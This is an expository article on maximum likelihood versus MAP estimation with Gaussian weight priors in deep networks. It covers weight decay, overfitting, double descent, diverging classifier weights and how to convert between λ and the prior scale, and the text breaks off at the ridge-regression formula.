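# Maximum a posteriori estimation with Gaussian weight priors in deep networks, compared with maximum likelihood

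## Likelihood, prior and posterior in neural network training

Maximum likelihood and maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation are two ways of choosing a statistical model's parameters from data. Maximum likelihood picks the values that make the observed data most probable. MAP estimation also uses a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameters chosen before seeing the data, and picks the values that maximize the likelihood multiplied by the prior density. In deep learning, the parameters are the weights of a neural network, often millions or billions of them, and the usual prior for each weight is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero. This prior penalizes large weights. Engineers usually apply this penalty, or a closely related one, through a training setting called weight decay.

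### The network as a probability model

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. The input x (the pixels of a photograph, say) passes through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The vector w contains all the weights. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, treat such a network as a conditional probability distribution P(y | x, w), which gives a probability for every possible output y when the weights and input are fixed.

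How the last layer's numbers become probabilities depends on the task. The statistician Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, writes down the usual cases. For classification the network has one output oₖ per class, and the softmax function turns these outputs into positive numbers that add up to one:

P(y = k | x, w) = exp(oₖ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

For regression, where y is a quantity such as a price or a temperature, the network has a single output f(x, w). In the model, each observed y equals this output plus zero-mean Gaussian noise with variance σ².

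Now take a training set D of N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), independent of one another once the weights are fixed. The probability of all the observed outputs is the product of the separate ones:

p(D | w) = p(y₁ | x₁, w) × p(y₂ | x₂, w) × … × p(y_N | x_N, w)

This expression, as a function of w with the data held fixed, is the likelihood. The name causes some confusion because the likelihood is not a probability distribution over weights and need not integrate to one over w. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida (2021) recommend the full phrase "the likelihood of the model parameters" for the observed data, which makes clear that the parameters are being evaluated, not the data.

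A product of many thousands of numbers below one is too small for a computer to handle comfortably, so in practice everyone takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A change of sign turns maximising into minimising. Dividing by N then gives the mean training loss:

L(w) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

The two standard loss functions of deep learning are both cases of this formula. Under Gaussian noise, one example contributes

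−log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

The second term does not contain w, and for a fixed σ² the factor in front of the square is constant, so minimising the loss means minimising the squared error. This equivalence holds only if the noise has the same variance for every example, which training with squared error implicitly assumes.

For class labels, each example contributes minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, which is the cross-entropy loss. The contribution is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01, so a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. Training a network on squared error or cross-entropy with no added term is maximum likelihood estimation.

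### Bayes' theorem and the two estimates

The likelihood ranks weight vectors by how well they account for the data. To get from there to a probability for the weights themselves takes one more ingredient, and Bayes' theorem shows where it goes:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Here p(w) is the prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. The left-hand side, p(w | D), is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. The denominator p(D) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. It is the same for every w, so it does not affect comparisons between weight vectors.

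The two estimates, side by side, are:

| Estimate | What it maximises | What it minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | p(D \| w) | −log p(D \| w) |
| MAP | p(D \| w) p(w) | −log p(D \| w) − log p(w) |

The MAP and maximum likelihood objectives differ only by the term −log p(w). If the prior is flat, meaning it has the same density everywhere, this term is constant and the two estimates coincide. (A flat density over an unbounded space cannot integrate to one, so it is a limiting case and not a real distribution.) If the prior is a zero-mean Gaussian, the term is a constant plus a multiple of the sum of squared weights.

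Maximum likelihood and MAP estimation can choose different weights. Suppose only two weight vectors, A and B, are possible, with prior probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The data have probability 0.02 under A and 0.01 under B, so maximum likelihood picks A. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.002 for A and 0.009 for B. The posterior probabilities are therefore about 0.18 and 0.82, and MAP picks B. With ten times as much data of the same kind, A's advantage in likelihood grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The prior still favours B by a factor of only 9, so both methods pick A.

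Roberts and Yaida make the same point in general terms: the loss summed over examples grows with the size of the data set while the prior's term does not, so one would "naively expect" the two estimates to become similar. But they point out that in a wide network, a continuum of weight vectors maximizes the likelihood, and which one training finds depends on the starting weights, the algorithm and its settings. However strongly the data rule out other weight vectors, the likelihood is the same for all those that fit equally well, so the prior and the training algorithm can still affect which one is chosen.

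MAP uses only the weight vector at the peak of the posterior, whereas a full Bayesian treatment would average the predictions of all weight vectors in proportion to their posterior probability. Roberts and Yaida call maximum likelihood the "impure" Bayesian approach and MAP the "less impure" one.

### Training, overfitting and calibration

No formula gives either estimate directly for a deep network, so training uses gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small distance the opposite way.

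w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The step size η is the learning rate, and one full pass through the training set is an epoch. Computing the gradient over the whole set for every step is slow, so, as Blundell and colleagues describe, practitioners randomly split the data in each epoch into equal subsets, called minibatches, and take a step on the average gradient of each. A set of 50,000 images in minibatches of 100 gives 500 steps per epoch. The loss surface of a deep network has many local minima and plateaus, so these steps are not guaranteed to reach the lowest point. For a large network, "the maximum likelihood estimate" is therefore shorthand for the weights at the end of a good training run on the unpenalised loss.

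The goal of training is good predictions on new data rather than a low training loss. Researchers therefore fit the weights on a training set, use a separate validation set to make choices such as when to stop training or how strong a penalty to use, and keep a test set aside for the final measurement. A network overfits when it fits chance patterns in the training examples that do not recur in other data. When this happens, the training loss usually keeps falling while the validation loss begins to rise, and the test loss ends up well above the training loss. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, call the difference between training error and test error the generalisation error.

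Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton described an early case in *Experiments on learning by back propagation* (1986). They built an artificial task that resembled speech recognition. The input was a noisy picture of sound energy in six frequency bands at nine moments, and the network had to decide whether the tone rose at the start or stayed level. The network had 54 inputs, 24 units in its middle layer and two outputs, with 1,344 connections. When trained on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, it used the particular noise in those examples to separate the hard cases, so it did poorly on examples with different noise.

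Plaut and colleagues recognized that nothing in the training could have prevented this, because a network with no strong assumptions about the task cannot distinguish a chance correlation in a small sample from a real one. A prior is one way to supply such assumptions. They instead used more data, generating a new example each time, 250,000 in all. The network reached 97.8% correct, which they judged close to the best possible.

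Only artificial tasks provide unlimited fresh examples. Most networks are trained with many passes over a fixed data set, and many are overparameterised, meaning they have enough weights to fit every training example exactly. One image classifier in the study by Zhang and colleagues had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

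Overfitting can make both a network's predictions and its confidence in them less reliable. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration can worsen while accuracy stays the same if the network's probabilities drift towards 0 and 1. Blundell and colleagues open their paper by saying that plain networks are prone to overfitting and often make overly confident decisions.

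### Where the penalty came from

Penalties on squared size are older than neural networks. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov studied the stability of inverse problems in 1943, and using such a penalty to stabilise a problem is now called Tikhonov regularisation. The technique arose separately in statistics as ridge regression. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, addressed a defect of least squares, which is maximum likelihood for a linear model with Gaussian noise. When the input variables overlap in what they measure, the fitted coefficients are likely to be unsatisfactory or wrong. Hoerl and Kennard proposed adding small positive quantities to the diagonal of the matrix XᵀX, which is used to compute the least-squares solution. Adding the same quantity to every diagonal entry is equivalent to penalising the squared size of the coefficients. The resulting estimates are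 biased, but their mean squared error can be smaller than that of least squares.

A 1986 report by Plaut and colleagues introduced weight decay to neural networks. At each update they also subtracted hw from every weight w, with h set to 0.001%. They did this mainly so that unhelpful weights would shrink toward zero and the remaining ones would be easier to interpret. They noticed that hw is the derivative of ½hw², so learning became a compromise between minimizing the error and minimizing the sum of squared weights. Hinton used weight decay again in 1987 on a shape-recognition task, and Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, credit it with a 76% improvement in performance on that task.

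In 1991, Krogh and Hertz's *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* explained why weight decay helped. They proved that in a linear network it selects the smallest weight vector that solves the task, and that a decay of the right strength also suppresses some of the effect of noise in the training targets. For networks with hidden layers, their argument was only approximate and applied close to a solution, so they added an experiment. They trained a network of about 8,400 weights on 400 to 5,000 words from NetTalk, a task of turning written English into phonemes, and tested it on 1,000 other words. Weight decay clearly lowered the squared error on the test words and, to a lesser extent, the share of wrong phonemes.

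By then the penalty had a standard form. Nowlan and Hinton wrote the cost as data misfit plus λ times complexity, took the sum of squared weights as the simplest measure of complexity, and suggested finding λ with a validation set. Buntine and Weigend (1991), in *Bayesian Back-Propagation*, interpreted the penalty term as a form of prior probability. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used the marginal likelihood, which he called the evidence, to compare models and penalise overly flexible ones.

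Neural network practitioners adopted weight decay because it helped, and the interpretation of it as a Gaussian prior came later. That prior seldom reflects anyone's considered belief about what a network's weights should be. This is not a reason to avoid using it, but the Bayesian derivation alone is not enough to justify the results.

Krogh and Hertz also argued that a network with fewer training examples than weights should not be expected to generalise well, and they noted that this agreed with the "folk-lore" of the time. Neal still holds that maximum likelihood in a network with many hidden units will lead to drastic overfitting. Yet his list of modern practices begins with much more complex networks and much more data, and he ends the list by asking why this works.

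In 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit even randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. Networks of the same design trained on the true labels often predict new images well, sometimes without any explicit penalty. A network that can memorise noise may therefore still generalise well, and a good test result is not necessarily due to the prior. Ten years later, weight decay is used throughout deep learning, but Kamber and Parhi still describe the theoretical understanding of why it helps as limited.

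## How maximum likelihood overfits

Maximum likelihood chooses weights only by the probability they give to the training data, which is partly noise. In regression, the weights fit this noise, and if the model also estimates the noise level, its likelihood can become infinite. In classification, the weights can grow without limit. Yet large unpenalised networks often generalise well, so the old warning against having more weights than examples does not always hold.

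### Regression with fewer weights than examples

Linear regression shows the first problem exactly. Suppose that each target is a weighted sum of p inputs plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². In matrix form y = Xw + ε, where X has one row for each of the N training examples and ε holds the N noise values. When p is smaller than N, the maximum likelihood estimate is the least-squares solution:

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = w + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

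The last term is the error in the estimate. It consists entirely of training noise that the fit has turned into weights.

The amount of noise the model fits depends on p. The noise values form a vector in N-dimensional space, and the fit reproduces the part of it that lies in the p-dimensional space spanned by the columns of X. On average, that part has a fraction p/N of the vector's squared length. The rest remains as training error, so the expected mean squared residual is σ²(N − p)/N.

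The mean squared training residual is also the maximum likelihood estimate of the noise variance. As *Variational Variance* (2020) sets out, one first minimises the squared error and then sets the variance to this residual. With 100 examples and 50 weights, the estimate is half the true variance on average. With 90 weights it is a tenth, and with 100 it is zero because the fit passes through every training point. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by N − p instead of N removes the bias, but only when there are fewer weights than examples.

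The absorbed noise makes predictions on new data worse. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables, the expected squared error on a new example is σ²(1 + p/(N − p − 1)). For 100 examples and 50 weights, this is about 2.02σ², four times the training error of 0.5σ². A perfect model would have an error of σ² on both the training data and new data.

### Double descent

The test error grows very quickly as p approaches N. Beyond that point infinitely many weight vectors fit the training set exactly, and the result depends on which one the algorithm returns. The usual choice is the one with the smallest norm (length), and its noise term is σ²N/(p − N − 1). For N = 100 and σ² = 1, the two formulas give:

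| Weights p | Training error | Test error added by fitted noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 98 |
| 110 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 |

The peak comes from the singular values of X, which measure how much the training inputs vary along different directions. To fit noise along one direction, the weights must change by the noise divided by the singular value. For Gaussian inputs, the smallest singular value is roughly |√N − √p|, which is about 2.9 at p = 50, close to zero at p = 100 and about 4.1 at p = 200. Near p = N, the training inputs hardly vary along one direction, so fitting even a little noise there requires very large weights. New inputs do vary along that direction, so the predictions have large errors. With many more weights than examples, small changes to many weights can fit the same noise.

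McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, derives the position of the peak and the shape of the curve from this smallest singular value. Calculations in *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) likewise show that the test error diverges where the smallest singular value reaches zero, which is also where the training error first reaches zero.

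This curve is called double descent because the test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, worked out its exact shape for two simple models and found that the second fall occurs even with noisy data, provided the algorithm chooses a suitable solution, such as the one with the smallest norm. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) traces similar observations back to 1995 and shows that, if p stays fixed, adding examples can raise the test error by moving the model towards the peak. With 100 weights, the noise term rises from about 1 at 50 examples to 98 at 98 examples.

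The table leaves out a second source of error. With fewer examples than weights, the data carry no information about some directions of w, and the smallest-norm solution is zero along them. For these Gaussian inputs, it recovers on average only a fraction N/p of the true weights, or a tenth at p = 1,000. The models at the far end of the curve may therefore do better or worse than the best small model, and *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) describes the outcome as unclear in general. It also points out that the peak appears only when the solution involves dividing by a value close to zero, so interpolation alone does not cause it. A well-chosen ridge penalty avoids that division.

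### Classification and diverging weights

In classification, the maximum likelihood estimate may not exist. This happens when a linear classifier with labels y of +1 or −1 and the model P(y | x, w) = 1/(1 + exp(−y wᵀx)) is trained on linearly separable data. Data are linearly separable if some weight vector u puts every example on the correct side of the boundary, so that y uᵀx is always positive. Scaling up u then raises the probability of every training label, so the likelihood approaches 1 as the weights go to infinity but does not reach 1 for any finite weights.

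Gradient descent still has to go somewhere. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps, with a small enough learning rate,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin separator. It defines the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and it is the shortest vector for which y wᵀx is at least 1 on every example.

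The logarithm comes from the shape of the loss. For a correctly classified example with a large margin, the loss is close to exp(−y wᵀx), and so is the size of its gradient. With a single weight and one example at x = 1, the weight grows at a rate of about e^−w, so w ≈ log t. With many examples, those nearest the boundary have exponentially larger gradients than the others. They therefore determine the direction in which the weights grow, and the boundary moves toward the position that maximizes its distance from them.

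The direction converges very slowly, with its distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinking like 1/log t over t training steps, while the training loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the distance. Training can therefore continue to improve a classifier long after the training loss looks negligible.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network (the standard design for images) on CIFAR-10 without any penalty. The theorem does not cover the whole network, but the measurements followed the same pattern:

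| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the error rate fell by over a quarter. Each validation image that remains misclassified adds more to the loss as the weights grow, because the network assigns ever less probability to its true class. Soudry and colleagues argue that the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and they recommend using the error rate to decide when to stop training. This is good advice for someone who needs only the predicted class, but the model has become worse for someone who relies on its probabilities.

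A small example separates the two effects. Suppose that x is either +1 or −1 and the label matches x, except that 5% of labels are flipped at random. A training set of 20 examples has a 36% chance of containing no flipped label. If that happens the data are separable, and training pushes the single weight w upwards for ever. On test data the expected loss is

0.95 log(1 + e^−w) + 0.05 log(1 + e^w)

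The lowest value is at w = log 19 ≈ 2.94, where the model's confidence is exactly 95%.

| w | Confidence | Expected test loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.363 | 95% |
| 2.94 | 95.0% | 0.199 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.257 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.500 | 95% |

With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent passes the best value of w after about 20 steps and reaches w = 10 after about 22,000. The predicted classes stay the same throughout, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the overfitting.

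If one of the 20 labels had been flipped, the growth would have stopped and the maximum likelihood estimate would have been exactly log 19. In large networks, a flipped label rarely has this effect. Real inputs differ in many details, and an overparameterised network can usually use some of them to fit the flipped example too, just as the networks of Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels, which makes the training data separable again.

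Part of the theory extends to deep networks. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes results for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Once the training loss is small enough, the weights of such a network also grow without limit, and their direction converges to one that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. That direction may not maximize the margin, even locally. Networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, are generally not homogeneous, and in 2022 Vardi described their behaviour as not well understood.

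### A noise variance that the model can choose

Squared-error training fixes the noise variance in advance. Some regression networks instead have two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that they can report more uncertainty for some inputs than for others. Apart from a constant, each example then contributes

½ [log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))²/σ²(x)]

to the loss. The second term normally prevents the variance from becoming too small. But if the network fits an example exactly, that term is zero, and the loss goes to minus infinity as σ² goes to zero. Each tenfold reduction in σ lowers the loss on that example by another 2.3. A test example that misses its prediction by 1 when σ = 0.01 has a squared-error term of 5,000.

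Fitting one training point exactly is enough to cause this. In *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) conclude that the fault lies in the objective, not the optimiser. They replaced the networks for the mean and the precision (the inverse of the variance) with smooth functions and proved that the unpenalised problem has no finite solution. Penalising only one of the two leaves the objective unbounded. Their proof that a solution exists with both penalties also assumes an upper limit on the precision. In practice, even a modest penalty on the mean can make the predictions nearly flat, so that the model treats almost all the structure in the data as noise. The settings that worked well lay in a fairly narrow region between these flat fits and collapse.

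Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* how the collapse happens in training. As the residuals vanish, the only remaining term in the variance gradient is proportional to 1/σ², so gradient descent reduces the variance faster as it gets smaller. In their experiments on molecular, face-image and tabular data, several existing methods produced variances close to zero, though inputs with larger errors often still had larger predicted variances. Multiplying all the variances by one constant, chosen on held-out data, restored a useful scale.

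Jordahn and colleagues doubt that penalising the mean is the right solution, since large networks often predict better after they interpolate. They prefer to train the mean first, freeze it, and fit the variance on examples the network has not seen. On most of their data sets this matched or beat joint training, and in one test 200 held-out examples were enough. Wong-Toi and colleagues are right that joint training without penalties has no solution, but fitting the variance on held-out data avoids that problem because the frozen network does not fit those examples exactly.

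The same defect occurs in generative models. In a mixture of Gaussians, if one component is centred on a single data point, the likelihood goes to infinity as that component's variance shrinks to zero. The resulting model generates data very poorly. *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2018) shows that the likelihood is also unbounded for deep models with Gaussian outputs that generate data from hidden variables.

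### Why unpenalised networks often generalise

Among weight vectors that fit the training data equally well, some training algorithms consistently prefer certain ones. This is implicit regularisation.

In linear regression, the gradient of the squared error is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so if gradient descent starts from zero, the weights remain such a sum. Only one interpolating weight vector, meaning one that fits the training data exactly, has this form. Any other interpolating vector differs from it by a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs, which adds length without changing the fit. Gradient descent therefore finds the shortest interpolating vector without a penalty on the weights, the same vector that Krogh and Hertz obtained with weight decay. From a different starting point, it finds the interpolating vector closest to the start.

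Neural networks seem to benefit from a similar preference, as Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro found in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014). They trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing size on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. The test error kept falling as they added more units, even though the extra units could not improve the fit and were classically expected to make the test error worse.

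Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether larger networks had lower test error only because they could represent the true labels better. They relabelled the data to agree with a small trained network, so that every larger network could represent the labels perfectly, and the test error still fell with size. When they then changed 5% of the labels at random, there was still no significant overfitting. Adding weight decay of the best strength gave only a slight improvement. They concluded that most weight vectors with zero training error would predict very badly and that the optimiser was avoiding them.

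These experiments measured error rates, not the networks' confidence. Neyshabur and colleagues also modified the cross-entropy loss to reach exactly zero at a large margin, because otherwise it would have had no minimum and the weights would have had to grow without limit. Their results are strong evidence that unpenalised networks can choose the right class, but not that their probabilities are good.

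Stopping early is another source of implicit regularisation. For linear regression starting from zero, t steps of gradient descent give exactly the same weights as a quadratic penalty that weakens as t grows. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) give the penalty's strength as s/((1 − ηs)^−t − 1) along a direction where XᵀX/N has eigenvalue s, with η the learning rate. With s = 1 and η = 0.1, the strength is about 0.54 after 10 steps and 0.005 after 50. They also recovered the penalty from the gradients of trained linear models, and it closely matched the theory.

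The method worked less well on deep networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. A single L2 penalty accounted for only a small part of the effect, and retraining with that penalty instead of dropout did not reproduce the test performance. The implicit biases of a deep network may be quite different from a bias toward small weights.

### Benign interpolation and Occam's razor

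Benign interpolation means fitting the training data perfectly and still generalising well. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, study it in regression, where it can happen even with noisy targets. The fitted function is then the sum of a simple part, which makes the useful predictions, and a spiky part, which makes it fit the noisy points but has little effect elsewhere.

A popular explanation is that training tends to select the simplest of the models that fit perfectly, and that simple models generalise better. Many researchers present this as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that the claim that simple models generalise better lacks support.

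Their argument begins with the classical theory of whole classes of models. The capacity of a class is, roughly, how flexibly its members can fit arbitrary data. If the capacity is small compared with the number of examples, then with high probability every model in the class has a training error close to its true error. This holds for any distribution of data. A badly chosen class can still give bad predictions, but the training error will probably be high enough to show it.

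Interpolating networks have no such guarantee. If 5% of labels are random errors, a classifier that fits them all has zero training error and a true error of at least 5%, however much data there is. The newer explanations therefore refer to properties of individual models, such as a small norm or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects these properties to good prediction as the classical theory does for classes of models. They say the word "simplicity" hides this gap by making an assumption about the data look like a general principle of method.

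Simplicity also depends on how one describes a model. The functions sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but infinite capacity as classifiers. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues proved in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) that interpolating solutions with few non-zero weights overfit pure noise. Solutions with a small squared norm can avoid this by spreading the noise thinly over many weights. A model with few non-zero weights seems at least as simple as one with many small weights, so simplicity alone doesn't determine which will predict better.

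One reasonable reply, which Vardi notes, is that gradient descent finds a large margin for linear classifiers, and known bounds link a large margin to good generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such bounds use the norm to define a class of models and then apply the classical argument to that class. For interpolating networks, the resulting bounds are typically too loose to be informative. Other bounds, based on how far a trained network can be compressed, are informative, but only if the data suit the chosen compression method. Vardi also says it is unclear how tight the margin bounds for deep networks are, so the generalisation of the networks people actually use is still not fully explained.

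Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to close this gap. The world may be simple, or the way people collect and organise data may make the data simple. They find the first idea too general to explain much. Each kind of data may also have its own structure. Photographs, for example, have statistical regularities that deep networks may be well suited to find, but the same inductive biases may work less well on tables of data.

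A model trained by maximum likelihood can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well, and the number of weights is a poor guide to whether it will. The likelihood doesn't determine which interpolating model is chosen, so the result depends on whether the training algorithm's implicit bias suits the data. Training error is zero either way, so only held-out data can show whether the model predicts well. Overconfidence is harder to avoid. On separable data, the weights keep growing even when gradient descent finds an excellent decision boundary, and an estimated noise variance still goes to zero when the mean fits every point.

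A Gaussian prior can limit this growth, but favoring small weights is also an assumption about the problem. No general theorem guarantees that the deep network with the smallest weights will predict best among those that fit the data equally well.

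## How a Gaussian prior becomes a penalty and shrinks the fit

A zero-mean Gaussian prior adds one term to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In linear regression, the term's effect can be calculated exactly, and it shrinks the fit most along the directions that the training data determine least. The term also gives classification a finite solution when the data are separable, and at the right strength it can remove the peak of the double descent curve.

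### From the prior to the L2 penalty

Suppose that a network has P weights, and that under the prior each one independently follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance τ². The density of the whole weight vector is the product of the separate densities:

p(w) = Πⱼ (2πτ²)^(−1/2) exp(−wⱼ² / (2τ²))

Its logarithm is

log p(w) = −(P/2) log(2πτ²) − ‖w‖² / (2τ²)

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. MAP estimation minimises −log p(D | w) − log p(w), which is now

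−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) + ‖w‖² / (2τ²) + (P/2) log(2πτ²)

The last term does not contain w, so dropping it leaves the minimum where it was. So does dividing everything by N, which turns the first term into the mean training loss L(w). The result is

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ = 1/(Nτ²)

The second term is the L2 penalty. *Laplace Redux* (2021) applies the same interpretation to deep classifiers, where cross-entropy corresponds to the likelihood and weight decay to the Gaussian prior, so ordinary regularised training gives a MAP estimate. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay as approximate MAP estimates, and compares them with Bayesian methods.

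For regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², multiplying the objective by 2Nσ² and dropping constants gives

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖²

Only the ratio σ²/τ² affects the estimate, so doubling the standard deviations of both the noise and the prior leaves it unchanged. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) gives the same ratio as the Bayesian interpretation of the ridge penalty. Some authors add the penalty to the sum of squared errors and others to the mean, and some leave out the factor of ½. The same value of λ in two papers can therefore correspond to very different priors.

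The penalty is quadratic because the exponent of a Gaussian is quadratic. A Laplace prior, whose density falls off as exp(−|w|), would give a penalty on the sum of absolute values, known as the lasso. As Hastie explains, the lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero, while ridge, the quadratic penalty, keeps all the variables and shrinks their coefficients. The slope of w²/2 is w, so the Gaussian prior's pull on a weight fades as the weight approaches zero, whereas the slope of |w| stays the same until the weight reaches zero.

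### The training step

The gradient of (λ/2)‖w‖² is λw. Adding it to the gradient of the loss gives the update

w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, a number slightly below one, and then takes the usual gradient step. This is the weight decay that Plaut and colleagues used in 1986, with their h equal to ηλ. For a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the multiplier is 0.99995, so a weight with no effect on the loss would halve in about 13,900 steps, or 28 epochs of 500 steps. The penalty is equivalent to this multiplication under plain gradient descent, but not under optimisers such as Adam that rescale the gradient separately for each weight.

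At a minimum of the penalised loss, the two parts of the update cancel, so every weight satisfies

wⱼ = −Nτ² ∂L/∂wⱼ

At the MAP estimate, a weight is nonzero only if moving it towards zero would raise the training loss. Unless all the weights are zero, the MAP estimate is therefore never exactly at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradient would be zero. With squared error, this means the network doesn't fit its training set perfectly, even when it has enough weights to do so. If the penalty is very weak, the difference may be too small to notice.

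### Converting between λ and τ

Rearranging λ = 1/(Nτ²) gives τ = 1/√(Nλ), so the prior's standard deviation can be calculated from λ and the number of training examples. *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* (2022), for example, reports experiments with λ = 0.0005. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that value corresponds to τ = 0.2, which puts about 95% of weights between −0.4 and 0.4 under the prior. A standard Gaussian prior, with τ = 1, corresponds to λ = 0.00002, a penalty 25 times weaker.

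| Training examples N | λ | Prior standard deviation τ |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.0005 | 0.63 |
| 50,000 | 0.0005 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.045 |
| 50,000 | 0.00002 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 |

For a fixed prior, λ is proportional to 1/N, because the log prior stays the same size while the log-likelihood grows. *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks* (2018) finds the same 1/N scaling in a method that fits a distribution over weights instead of a single estimate. The regularisation disappears in the limit of infinite data.

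In linear regression, the prior can be expressed as extra data. Hastie shows that ridge regression gives the same answer as least squares on a training set with one artificial example added per weight. In each artificial example, one input equals √(σ²/τ²), the other inputs are zero, and the target is zero. The number of artificial examples stays the same as real examples are added, so the real ones eventually dominate.

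If an engineer moves from 50,000 examples to a million and leaves λ at 0.0005, the prior variance τ² becomes 20 times smaller, and the penalty doesn't fade relative to the data as it would under a fixed prior. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the engineer wants λ to do, but keeping λ constant is hard to describe as holding one fixed belief about the weights.

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) describes it as common knowledge that good weight decay settings are much smaller than MAP with a sensible prior would suggest. Its prior has variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to each unit, which keeps signals at a similar scale from layer to layer. For a unit with 576 inputs, this gives τ ≈ 0.059. With 50,000 images, that corresponds to λ ≈ 0.0058, more than ten times the 0.0005 in the example above.

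### Scaling the prior for minibatches

Training code usually averages the loss over a minibatch of B examples, and the prior has to be on the same scale. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, write the correct gradient estimate as

−(1/B) Σ ∇log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) − (1/N) ∇log p(w)

where the sum runs over the minibatch. The prior's gradient carries a factor of 1/N whatever the batch size, because the minibatch average is an estimate of the average over the whole training set.

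When the loss is averaged over a minibatch, −log p(w) should be divided by N, the number of training examples. A natural mistake is to add it undivided, which makes the penalty N times too strong. With 50,000 examples and an intended τ of 1, λ becomes 1 instead of 0.00002, which is equivalent to using a prior with τ ≈ 0.0045. At a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty would then remove a tenth of every weight at each step. Dividing by the minibatch size B instead of N also makes the penalty too strong, by a factor of 500 when B is 100. If the code sums the minibatch losses instead of averaging them, −log p(w) should be multiplied by B/N.

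Scaling errors also occur in published research. Wenzel and colleagues name two papers on sampling from a neural network's posterior whose original code accidentally rescaled the posterior.

### Shrinkage in linear regression

For a linear model, the penalised objective has an explicit minimum. Writing κ for the ratio σ²/τ², it is

ŵ = (XᵀX + κI)⁻¹Xᵀy

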